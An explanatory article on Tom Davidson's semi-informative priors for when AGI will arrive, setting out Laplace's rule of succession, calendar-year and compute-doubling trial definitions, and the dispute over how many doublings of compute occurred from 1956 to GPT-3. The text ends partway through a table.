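# Counting doublings of compute as attempts at AGI: a prior for when AGI will arrive

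## What is a semi-informative prior about when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical stage at which computer programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. Building it has been a central aim of AI research since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. People who forecast its arrival usually extrapolate the progress of current systems, estimate how much computation AGI would need, or ask researchers for their opinion. A semi-informative prior is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, based only on how much effort has gone into building it, the fact that this effort has not yet succeeded, and comparisons with other technologies.

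Tom Davidson developed the method for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). The definition of AGI above is his. A single general system would meet it, and so would a collection of narrow programs that together cover the whole range of tasks.

Davidson poses the question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year. Each message lists the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of compute (the arithmetic operations used to develop AI systems), and states whether AGI exists yet. So far the answer has always been no. What probability should this person assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year?

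The recluse knows that scientific fields have reached some very ambitious goals, that this tends to take decades, and that inventions on the scale of AGI are rare. They don't know what AI systems can do, how researchers build them, or when experts expect AGI. Davidson calls this way of forecasting the "outside view", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and offers the result as a starting point that evidence about actual AI systems should move up or down. The word "prior" fits for this reason, even though the distribution already takes account of the failures up to 2020. Most of Davidson's figures are for AGI by the end of 2036, which makes them easy to compare with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was above 10%.

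### Laplace's rule of succession

The natural tool for someone who knows only a run of outcomes comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, p, and began by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n sunrises in n days, the probability of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, rank this as the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how to reason from repeated cases to the next one. John Norton recounts that Laplace dated the start of history to five thousand years ago and expressed the probability of another sunrise as a bet at odds of about 1.8 million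 to one.

Each year is a trial that succeeds if someone builds AGI, and so far every trial has failed. Each failure shifts belief towards lower values of p, the chance of success per trial, so the estimate of p falls even though p itself stays fixed. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance for 2022, if 2021 also failed, was 1/67. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

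Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The recluse knows that hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. A lower starting chance would also have produced a lower figure for 2036. Laplace's rule ignores what we know about the thing being forecast. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter summary, points out that the rule would make the same predictions about a ladder to the moon. It would also lead someone who passes a month-old building to expect its demolition in about a month, though everyone knows that buildings last longer than that.

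A second fault is that the result depends on the length of a trial, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length. The chance of AGI in the first decade of research is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have both watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, while the other counts it as ten one-year trials and finds a 52% chance.

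This second fault matters less as failures accumulate. Monthly trials give a 20.0% chance of AGI by 2036 and two-year trials give 19.5%, so the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast. Sevilla and Erdil remove the fault entirely by treating time as continuous. Under their rule, the chance of success in the next t years, after T years without success, is t/(T + t), whatever the unit of time. For AGI by 2036, that is 16/80, or 20%. This doesn't fix the first fault, and they warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Both conditions held for AGI in 1956.

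### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's repeated trials but turns the assumptions behind them into four inputs that a forecaster has to choose.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. The probability reflects how hard AGI looked at the outset, and comparisons with other technologies inform its value.

The fewer virtual successes the prior has, the faster failures lower the estimate. The name comes from Laplace's formula, which gives the same answers as a simple tally of successes and failures that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

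The third input is the date or level at which counting starts, chosen so that earlier failures provide little evidence about the chances of success afterward. When counting calendar years, Davidson mostly starts in 1956. The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a year or a fixed proportional increase, such as a doubling, in researchers' work or in compute.

The first two inputs determine the update rule:

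E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here p is the unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, and E(p) is its expected value given what has happened so far, which is also the probability to assign to success on the next trial. The probability that the first trial succeeds is 1/N, n is the number of failed trials since counting began, and v is the number of virtual successes. The formula comes from adding the real trials to the imaginary ones. If v successes make up a fraction 1/N of the imaginary trials, there are vN imaginary trials. Adding n real failures gives v successes in vN + n trials, or v/(vN + n), and dividing top and bottom by v gives the formula. With N = 2 and v = 1, it becomes Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

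Choosing v, the number of virtual successes, means judging how much to learn from failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail, one virtual success gives a new estimate of 1/200. With ten, the estimate falls only to 1/110, although a hundred failures in a row would be fairly surprising if the chance really were 1/100. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/1100, which would make sense only for someone who had thought from the start that AGI must be either very easy or extremely hard. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable and mostly uses 1.

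With one virtual success, a forecast over many trials takes a single fraction. Let M = N − 1. After n failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(M + n + 1), so it fails with probability (M + n)/(M + n + 1). If it does fail, the trial after it fails with probability (M + n + 1)/(M + n + 2). Multiplying m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance that all m trials fail is (M + n)/(M + n + m). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

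m/(M + n + m)

Before any failures n is zero, and the formula gives one half when m equals M. So M is the prior median, the number of trials by which success was 50% likely at the outset. Raising M has the same effect as observing more failures. Someone who starts with a median of 19 trials has the same beliefs as someone who started with a median of 9 and then saw ten trials fail, and both will update in the same way on later results. Laplace's rule sets M = 1, and Sevilla and Erdil's sets M = 0.

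The formula also shows how to remove the problem with trial length. If a forecaster who thinks AGI was 50% likely within 299 years counts in months instead, M, n and m all grow twelvefold and the fraction stays the same. This works because the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability to suit the size of the trial, instead of leaving it at 1/2 for every size.

### The calendar-year prior

Davidson's central choice for calendar years is a first-trial probability of 1/300, with one virtual success and a count that starts in 1956. Then M is 299, n is 64 for the years 1957 to 2020, and m is 16 for the years 2021 to 2036:

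16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 = 4.2%

That is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. (Davidson's overall estimate, which also draws on versions that count researchers and compute, is about 8%.) The first-trial probability is a third of one percent, and the chance over sixteen years is 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. Starting at 4% a year would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 15%.

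The 64 years without AGI lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. Had no trials yet taken place, the chance of success within sixteen years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%, compared with 4.2% after the failures. Someone who expected to wait about three centuries would not be very surprised by six decades of failure. Davidson concludes that sceptics cannot justify a very low forecast just by pointing out how long people have been trying. A figure near 1% has to come from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, or from evidence that the recluse does not have.

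The other inputs matter little here for the same reason. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving the number of virtual successes lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 4.8%. The first-trial probability makes far more difference, as these figures show for one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 50 years | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
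|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

### Where 1/300 comes from

To choose a row of this table, Davidson looks at four groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect, and gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have sometimes moved fast. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. Davidson lists eleven achievements of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so Davidson discounts it and conservatively gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort, which corresponds to the 1/300 row. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50, and Davidson thinks anything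 below 1/3000 is too pessimistic for a field with this much talent and money.

Two other comparisons give upper limits on the yearly chance of AGI. AGI would transform work and society, and Davidson counts only two earlier developments that did so on a similar scale, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. If such developments occur in proportion to general technological progress, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130. The second comparison is with other research goals. Scientific fields are pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies, and a forecaster who gave each a high chance would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone should expect. This suggests a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view.

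The last comparison is with famous mathematical conjectures, which the research group AI Impacts found have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. This comparison has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

From all this Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and, if pressed for one number, about 1/300, "perhaps higher". Davidson uses no formula to combine the four comparisons, calls all the arguments "fairly weak", and says these groups were chosen because they yielded usable numbers, not because they were the most relevant ones available. A reasonable person could choose a number three times higher or lower, which is enough to move the probability of AGI by 2036 across Davidson's range, from 1.5% to 8.9%. Hindsight may also have affected the estimate. Anyone who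 decides in 2021 how hard AGI should have looked in 1956 already knows that it did not arrive. If that knowledge lowered the starting chance, updating on the same failures counts them twice.

So the 4.2% forecast for 2036 is best read as following from one judgement, that AGI had about a one in four chance of arriving within the first century of AI research. That judgement is defensible but imprecise. The calendar-year version also treats every year as an equal attempt, so 1957, when the field was a few months old, counts as much as 2019, when about 22,400 researchers published work in it.

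## Why count doublings of compute, and is each one equally likely to succeed?

A year in which researchers train far larger AI systems than ever before looks like a more serious attempt at AGI than a year in which little changes. Davidson therefore offers two alternatives to the calendar-year prior. The researcher-year prior counts proportional increases in the total years researchers have spent on AI. The compute prior counts proportional increases in compute. It draws on the claim that more compute is a key driver of progress, for which Davidson cites Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and OpenAI's work on scaling laws.

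### What counts as a trial

In the compute prior, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop a single AI system. If the largest system so far took 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), the next trial happens when someone develops a system with 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP. Developing more systems at or below 10²³ FLOP adds no trials, however much researchers learn from them.

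The 1% step is chosen for convenience. As with months and years, changing the size of the step doesn't change the answer. A doubling contains about 70 steps of 1%, and a factor of ten contains about 231. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster thought AGI was 50% likely within 30 doublings of the starting level, that 40 doublings have since failed to produce it, and that 10 more are on the way. The formula m/(M + n + m) gives 10/(30 + 40 + 10), or a 12.5% chance of AGI within those 10 doublings. Counting in 1% steps instead would multiply all three numbers by about 70 and leave the ratio unchanged.

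| Size of one trial | Prior median (M) | Failures so far (n) | Trials to come (m) | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 2,090 | 2,786 | 697 | 1/2,091 | 12.5% |
| Doubling | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1/31 | 12.5% |
| Factor of ten | 9.03 | 12.04 | 3.01 | 1/10 | 12.5% |

Coarse steps introduce a small rounding error, because half a step of progress doesn't count until someone completes the other half. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01%, so the error is too small to notice.

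Davidson would ideally count all the compute that AI researchers have ever used, but he uses the compute of the largest system instead because the total is harder to measure and forecast. The two measures give the same number of doublings as long as they grow in proportion. If laboratories put most of their new hardware into many small experiments, the largest system's compute would barely grow while the total grew quickly, and the counts would differ. Davidson also finds the narrower measure interesting in its own right because it expresses the hypothesis that bigger individual systems are what bring AGI closer.

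An earlier draft of Davidson's report counted 1% falls in the price of compute instead. But the size of the largest system depends on both the price of compute and how much someone is willing to spend. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest systems rose more than tenfold every two years, and a count based on price would have left out that increase.

### The growth model behind the definition

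Davidson justifies proportional steps with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Jones's model, the speed of technological progress depends on how many researchers are at work and on how much progress they and their predecessors have already made. The number of researchers at work is also the rate at which total researcher-years accumulate. Davidson lets the largest amount of compute so far, C, take the place of that total, so the rate at which C grows takes the place of the number of researchers:

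dA/dt = δ(dC/dt)A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, δ is a positive constant, and the exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive, but a negative φ means that later discoveries are harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating, with A at zero when C is zero, gives

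A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δC

which rearranges to

A = kC^m, where m = 1/(1−φ)

and k is another positive constant. Technology therefore grows as a power of compute, and the same percentage increase in compute always buys the same percentage improvement in technology. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2, so 1% more compute improves the technology by 2.01% and a doubling improves it fourfold. With φ = −1, m is 1/2 and a doubling of compute improves the technology by only 41%.

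The last assumption is that every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. It follows that every 1% increase in compute is also equally likely to produce AGI. A forecaster doesn't need to know φ, because φ only affects how much each doubling of compute improves technology, and the forecaster already has to allow for that when choosing M.

The derivation needs φ to be below 1. If φ were 1, technology would grow exponentially with C, and each extra unit of compute, rather than each extra percent, would bring the same percentage improvement. In Jones's original version, φ = 1 would mean that technology improves at an ever faster percentage rate as the number of researchers grows. Jones argued for values below 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

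This evidence is about researchers, and Davidson applies it to compute by analogy, in what the report calls a toy model. The conclusion also depends mostly on the last assumption, that each 1% improvement in AI technology has an equal chance of producing AGI. This is very close to assuming the same thing about compute, and nobody has a scale for measuring a 1% improvement. So the derivation shows that proportional counting fits a respectable theory of research, but someone who doubted the conclusion would have little reason to accept the premise. Davidson acknowledges that the premise is "not a trivial claim" but defends it on the grounds that successive 1% improvements seem to involve similar amounts of qualitative progress and that the amount of effort AGI requires is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

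The compute prior does not account for researchers' labour. A laboratory can double its compute in six months by spending more, or wait several years for cheaper chips while its researchers develop better methods, and the prior treats both doublings as identical attempts. Davidson suggests a possible improvement, which is to count 1% increases in a combined measure such as L^α C^(1−α), where L is researchers' labour, C is compute and α is the relative importance of labour.

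The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the work before publication, begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. The compute prior has this problem because its one-line definition depends on a value for φ and on a judgement about what counts as equal progress, and the proof that connects them is in an appendix.

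### What goes wrong with absolute units

The obvious alternative is to treat every operation, or every block of 10²⁰ operations, as one trial. If M is now an amount of compute, and no trials have yet taken place, the chance of AGI by the time the largest system uses C operations is

C/(M + C)

At a tenth of M this is 1/11, or 9%, and at ten times M it is 10/11, or 91%. So 82% of the probability falls within two orders of magnitude, whatever the value of M. Anyone who counts this way is claiming to have known, before the research began, how much compute AGI would take to within a factor of ten either way. Davidson finds this implausible. The recluse doesn't have this knowledge, and it is hard to see where anyone could have got it.

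The predicted dates are falsely precise too. An input that grows tenfold every decade crosses two orders of magnitude in twenty years. Davidson likewise finds that when inputs grow exponentially, absolute counting puts most of the probability of AGI into a period of about twenty years. If compute grew tenfold every two years, that period would be only four years.

Absolute counting also responds strangely to failure. Once C is much larger than M, the next doubling's chance of success, C/(M + 2C), stays at almost exactly one half however many doublings fail. For an input that grows by 11% a year, this gives about a 10% chance of AGI every year. As Davidson observes of the equivalent rule for researchers, even a million years of failure would leave the forecaster just as optimistic about the following year. With proportional steps, each failed doubling lowers the chance that the next one succeeds.

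Proportional counting spreads the probability much more widely. With the made-up median of 30 doublings, the chance of AGI passes 9% after 3 doublings but reaches 91% only after 300, when compute has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. This is arguably too much spread, because it leaves a 9% chance that AGI needs more compute than any civilisation could ever assemble. A forecaster who can name an upper limit should use a different distribution, but for someone with no idea of the right order of magnitude, too much spread is a safer mistake than too little. Davidson adds that extra investment in innovation generally brings diminishing returns, another reason to expect less from the ten-billionth unit of compute than from the tenth.

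### Could the first doublings have succeeded?

The compute prior assumes that every doubling of compute has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure lowers the estimate of that chance, so the estimate is highest for the first doubling. Davidson's main version starts counting from the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956. Under this prior, going from one dollar's worth to two was more likely to produce AGI, judged in advance, than any doubling since, including those that led to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million.

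Nobody believes that each doubling is equally likely to succeed, and Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. AGI would have to build on many earlier discoveries, and in the 1950s most of them had not yet been made. Davidson discusses the problem at greatest length in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the work.

Some readers have gone further and objected that "the first trial" has no clear meaning. Inventors had been making electric lamps for decades before Thomas Edison began testing filaments, and it isn't obvious which lamp should count as the first attempt. Edison's tests resemble repeated trials with a steady chance of success, because the rest of the invention was largely in place by then, but the earlier work doesn't. Thinking in terms of M removes part of this objection. The forecaster judges how many doublings AGI was likely to take,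 and the first-trial probability for a 1% step follows from that judgement, so nobody has to picture the first step as a real event. But M counts doublings from a starting point, so the forecaster still has to say where the attempts began.

The computer scientist Joe Halpern, another reviewer, worried that the odds of reaching AGI could change along the way. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, he argued, forecasters ought to recalculate the odds after each one. A government might also turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Halpern also objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. He would have preferred a set of distributions, each with a degree of confidence, and some allowance for factors no one has thought of. Davidson accepted that the method probably leaves such factors out and that its results give only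 one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

Counting compute handles some of Halpern's examples better than counting years does. If a government bans large training projects, the doublings stop too, so no trials take place and the forecast doesn't change. But the compute prior can't account for a breakthrough, which changes what a given amount of compute can do.

Davidson's simplest answer is to start counting from when success became possible. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years can start in 1966. Davidson admits this is a rough fix, because the true chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in a single year.

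A more ambitious answer is that forecasters can do without the story about trials. They need a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and repeated trials are just one way to get it. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives on exactly the nth trial, judged before the first, is approximately M/(M + n)². This probability is highest at the start and declines gradually, reaching a quarter of its initial value by the Mth trial. If other reasonable distributions give similar forecasts, it doesn't matter much that the trials are a fiction.

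To test this, Davidson compared the calendar-year estimate with two flatter curves. One treats the yearly chance of AGI as known from the start, so failures don't change it. The other makes AGI equally likely to arrive in each year, as judged from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Calendar-year prior | Yearly chance known and fixed | Every year equally likely, as seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
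| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036, and none of the alternatives as much as doubles the original estimate. On this basis and others, Davidson expects that any reasonable alternative would change the result by less than a factor of two, if the forecaster keeps the same beliefs about how hard AGI is and about future inputs. Davidson doesn't regard the argument as watertight, and lists eleven other families of distribution that someone might try. (One of them, the Lomax distribution, turns out to be what Davidson's own prior becomes when the trials are made very small.)

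The flatter curves still don't answer the original complaint, though. If the first attempts were hopeless, the curve should begin near zero and rise.

### When AGI takes several achievements

Davidson produces a rising curve by supposing that AGI requires achieving several independent goals, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each goal gets its own semi-informative prior with the same inputs, and AGI arrives once people have achieved them all. The chance of AGI is therefore the product of the chances for the separate goals.

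If AGI requires achieving two goals, each needs about a 50% chance of success within a century to keep the overall chance at 25%. That means a first-trial probability of 1/100 and an M of 99 for each goal. AGI is then very unlikely in the early years, as it should be. The chance of achieving both goals in the first year is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the original version.

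By the end of 2020 the chance of having achieved both would have been (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by the end of 2036 it would be (80/179)², or 20.0%. AGI had not arrived by 2020, so the forecast for 2036 is the difference between the two, divided by the chance of no AGI by 2020:

(0.200 − 0.154)/(1 − 0.154) = 5.4%

Making the early years harder has raised the forecast above the original calendar-year estimate of 4.2%. With a hundred goals it rises further, to 6.9%. This happens because every version keeps the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, so probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones, much of it to the decades after 2020. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI overtakes the original version's after 25 to 50 years.

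Davidson also simulated a stricter version in which the steps must happen in order, with at most one per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer than in the original version, then overtakes it after about 50 years. After that, the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

This is a good answer to the objection that the prior is too pessimistic or too optimistic about the 2030s just because it is wrong about the 1950s. But it depends on two choices that critics could reasonably reject.

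The calculation fixes the chance of AGI within a century at 25%. If AGI requires meeting a hundred goals, each goal must then have about a 99% chance of being met within a century and roughly a 40% chance in its first year, which means the goals are easy. Someone who thinks that AGI requires a hundred hard discoveries should lower the 25%, which would also lower the forecast for 2036. Davidson responds that the 25% already allows for this, because the past technologies it is based on also required many separate advances. Still, Davidson accepts that a very low forecast follows from starting at 1/1000, assuming a hundred goals and fixing the chance of AGI over five centuries instead of one. Davidson gives that view some weight but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in it.

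The other choice is to assume nothing about how many goals remain. The models use only the fact that at least one was unfinished in 2020, so it may have been the last. The number of remaining goals greatly affects the estimate. Suppose that people had worked on every remaining goal since 1956, and that each had a 50% chance of being achieved in its first year, as under Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% with one goal left, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three.

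Those last figures exaggerate, because the goals are independent and success at one gives no reason to expect success at the others. Someone who has watched researchers achieve 997 goals out of a thousand would be as pessimistic about the final three as someone who started with only three. Real achievements in AI tend to share methods, so a long run of successes ought to make the remaining goals look easier. The basic point still holds, though less strongly. Evidence about what AI systems still can't do could outweigh everything in the prior, and the recluse can ignore it only because the thought experiment excludes it.

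Davidson worked out these examples in calendar years, but the same algebra applies to doublings. In the made-up case with a median of 30 doublings and 40 failures, splitting AGI into two goals again makes only a modest difference. If the chance of achieving both goals within the first 30 doublings stays at 50%, the split raises the chance of AGI in the next 10 doublings from 12.5% to 14.2%.

Hopeless early attempts also distort the compute prior because the formula counts their failures as evidence about how hard AGI is, even though they could never have succeeded. This hardly matters for calendar years, where the number of failures is small compared with the median, but in the made-up compute case it is larger than the median. If the first 20 of the 40 doublings had no chance of success, and the median of 30 applies from that point on, the forecast becomes 10/(30 + 20 + 10), or 16.7%, a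 third higher than before.

Later doublings may also not be equally likely to succeed. Davidson points out that no one would spend $100 billion on a single system unless earlier, cheaper systems had shown good results. Investors pay for the next doubling partly because the last one worked, so the fact that it happens is some evidence that AGI is closer. The compute prior leaves out that evidence. A forecaster who knows only the inputs therefore probably has reason to give recent doublings a somewhat higher chance of success than a constant rate implies, although investors can be wrong and Davidson's model doesn't give the size of the correction.

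## Where does the count start, and how many doublings passed between 1956 and 2020?

The examples so far used an invented figure of 40 failed doublings. To find the real figure, a forecaster needs to know the largest amount of compute anyone had used by 2020 and needs a starting level to compare it with. Good estimates of the 2020 amount exist, but the forecaster has to choose the starting level.

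### Why the count can't start at zero

Doubling zero gives zero, so the count can't start at zero compute. Halving an amount never brings it to zero, so a count that started there would include infinitely many doublings before the first AI program finished running.

Counting from zero compute would make the number of doublings infinite, which would ruin the forecast in two ways. Before any trials, AGI would seem certain to arrive with the first small amount of compute, because infinitely many trials with the same nonzero chance of success must include a success. After those trials had failed, n would be infinite, and the formula m/(M + n + m) would give AGI no chance of ever arriving.

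Davidson avoids this by assuming that the compute one dollar could buy in 1956 was not enough to produce AGI, and counting only the increases beyond it. Davidson calls the one-dollar figure arbitrary. The researcher-year prior has the same problem, but there the growth rate determines a starting level, and nothing similar does so for compute. Davidson assumes that AI technology was already growing steadily by 1956, which implies that people had done some research before then. If the number of researchers had always grown by 11% a year, for example, the total researcher-years to date would be nine or ten times the current number of researchers.

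The count can't start below one operation, because a program can't use less than that. Going from one operation to the largest system of 2020 takes 78 doublings, so the count can't exceed 78.

### From one dollar to GPT-3

Davidson's end point is GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in its database of notable AI models, with nothing larger up to the end of 2020. The next largest were AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, and Google's chatbot Meena. Each used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, so without GPT-3 the count would be about one and a half doublings lower.

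The growth from one dollar's worth of compute to GPT-3 has two components. Davidson estimates that the price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, so a dollar bought 10¹¹ times as many operations at the end as at the beginning. That makes 36.5 doublings. Spending on the largest system rose from $1 to $4.6 million, which is 6.66 orders of magnitude, or 22.1 doublings. Together they give

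11 + 6.66 = 17.66 orders of magnitude = 58.7 doublings

or about 59 doublings in 64 years, one every thirteen months. In 1% steps, it is about 4,090 failed trials.

Working backwards from GPT-3 gives the starting level in operations. GPT-3's developers got about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per dollar, so at prices 10¹¹ times higher, a dollar would have bought about 650,000 operations. IBM's 1961 Stretch supercomputer, which took 2.4 microseconds per multiplication, could have done that many multiplications in under two seconds.

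This is very close to what AI researchers were using at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network from 1957, took 690,000 operations to train. The match is a coincidence, since Davidson picked a round number of dollars, but it means the starting level is realistic. A forecaster who started from the Perceptron would also count 59 doublings.

Other early systems would make worse starting points. Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Bell Laboratories built in 1950 to learn its way through a maze, used about 40 operations, and counting from there gives 73 doublings. By 1960 researchers had trained three systems using 430 million to 720 million operations each, including Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM. Counting from the largest of these, a later perceptron, gives 49 doublings. Epoch AI has no compute figures for the four systems it lists from 1952 to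 1955, so we can't tell from its database what the record was when the Dartmouth workshop met.

Such old figures are rough, but even a large error in them has little effect on the number of doublings. Epoch AI grades its estimates by reliability and intends even the lowest grade to be accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. An error of that size in the starting level would change the count by about five doublings.

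The doublings were unevenly spaced. In Epoch AI's data, ten of the 59 came between the Perceptron Mark I and the perceptron of 1960. The next record came in June 1987, when researchers used 28 billion operations to train NetTalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English text. By Davidson's definition of a trial, no attempts at AGI took place during those 27 years, at least among systems whose compute Epoch AI could estimate. The other 49 doublings date from 1987 or later. The uneven spacing doesn't affect the forecast made in 2021, because the formula uses only the total. But someone making a forecast in 1986 would have counted just ten failures under the compute prior, compared with about thirty under the calendar-year prior.

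### Disagreement about the price of compute

The 11 orders of magnitude come from data in a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy. But in a footnote, Davidson puts the fall in price at 13.5 orders of magnitude. With the same growth in spending, compute would have grown by 20.2 orders of magnitude, or 67 doublings. The larger fall in price would also mean that one dollar bought only about 2,000 operations in 1956.

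Davidson's published forecasts imply a third count, 56 failures. The difference is clearest when M is small, because the number of failures then matters most. With a median of about three doublings and $100 million spent on the largest system in 2036, 59 failures give a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, but Davidson's table has 16%. Using 56 failures reproduces that figure and nearly all the others, including the 7.0% and 13% for Davidson's preferred inputs under two assumptions about future spending. However, a footnote lists those two forecasts as 6.9% and 12%, which match 59 failures.

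Inflation might explain the missing three doublings. A dollar in 1961 was worth nearly eight dollars in 2013, and a factor of eight is three doublings. If the price data were adjusted for inflation, and the calculation treated the starting dollar as a 1956 dollar, the count would be about 56. Davidson doesn't discuss the difference, so this is a guess.

Long-run price data give only a rough figure for how far the price of computing fell between 1956 and 2020. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) collects several estimates of how quickly computing power per dollar has grown since the 1940s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that it took 7.7 years to grow tenfold when measured in floating-point operations per second, the kind that FLOP counts, but 5.6 years when measured in general computer instructions. The economist William Nordhaus found roughly five years, using a mix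 of additions and multiplications. Over 64 years, these rates imply that the price fell by 8.3, 11.4 and 12.8 orders of magnitude. Davidson's 11 is well inside this range, while 13.5 is slightly above it.

The higher figure may come from a different kind of data. Davidson's sources include AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015), which lists the price, at various dates, of hardware that performs a billion operations per second. The price fell from $18.7 billion in 1961 to three cents in October 2017, or by 11.8 orders of magnitude in under 57 years. At that pace it would fall by about 13.4 orders of magnitude in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020. But AI Impacts warns that the list is not necessarily credible and mixes theoretical peak speeds with measured ones. The three-cent figure is based on the theoretical peak speed of gaming graphics cards doing low-precision arithmetic.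 If those cards had run at full speed for three years, each dollar spent on them would have bought about fifty times as many operations as GPT-3's developers got per dollar.

The 1961 entry on the same list is a better check because it shows what a dollar could buy near the start of the count. A Stretch computer cost $7.78 million and would have done about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications if it ran nonstop for three years, or 5 million per dollar of the purchase price. If computing power per dollar had grown tenfold in the previous five years, a dollar in 1956 would have bought about 500,000 multiplications. At Sandberg and Bostrom's slower rate, it would have bought about 1.1 million. These estimates leave out staff, electricity and the time real machines stood idle. Still, they are close to the 650,000 operations implied by a fall of 11 orders of magnitude and hundreds of times higher than the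 2,000 implied by 13.5, so 59 is the better count.

### How much the starting level matters

How the disagreement affects the forecast depends on the prior median, M. For Davidson, M depends on an exchange rate, X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, M is about 18 doublings if X is 1, and about 91 if X is 5, the value Davidson prefers.

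The table applies m/(M + n + m) to several starting levels. Davidson assumes that compute becomes a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that spending on the largest system reaches $100 million or $100 billion, so m is 11.1 or 21.1. Each percentage is the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020.

| Starting level | Failures by 2020 (n) | X = 1, $100 million | X = 1, $100 billion | X = 5, $100 million | X = 5, $100 billion |
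|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 78.0 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| $1, if prices fell by 13.5 orders of magnitude | 67.0 | 11.5% | 19.8% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
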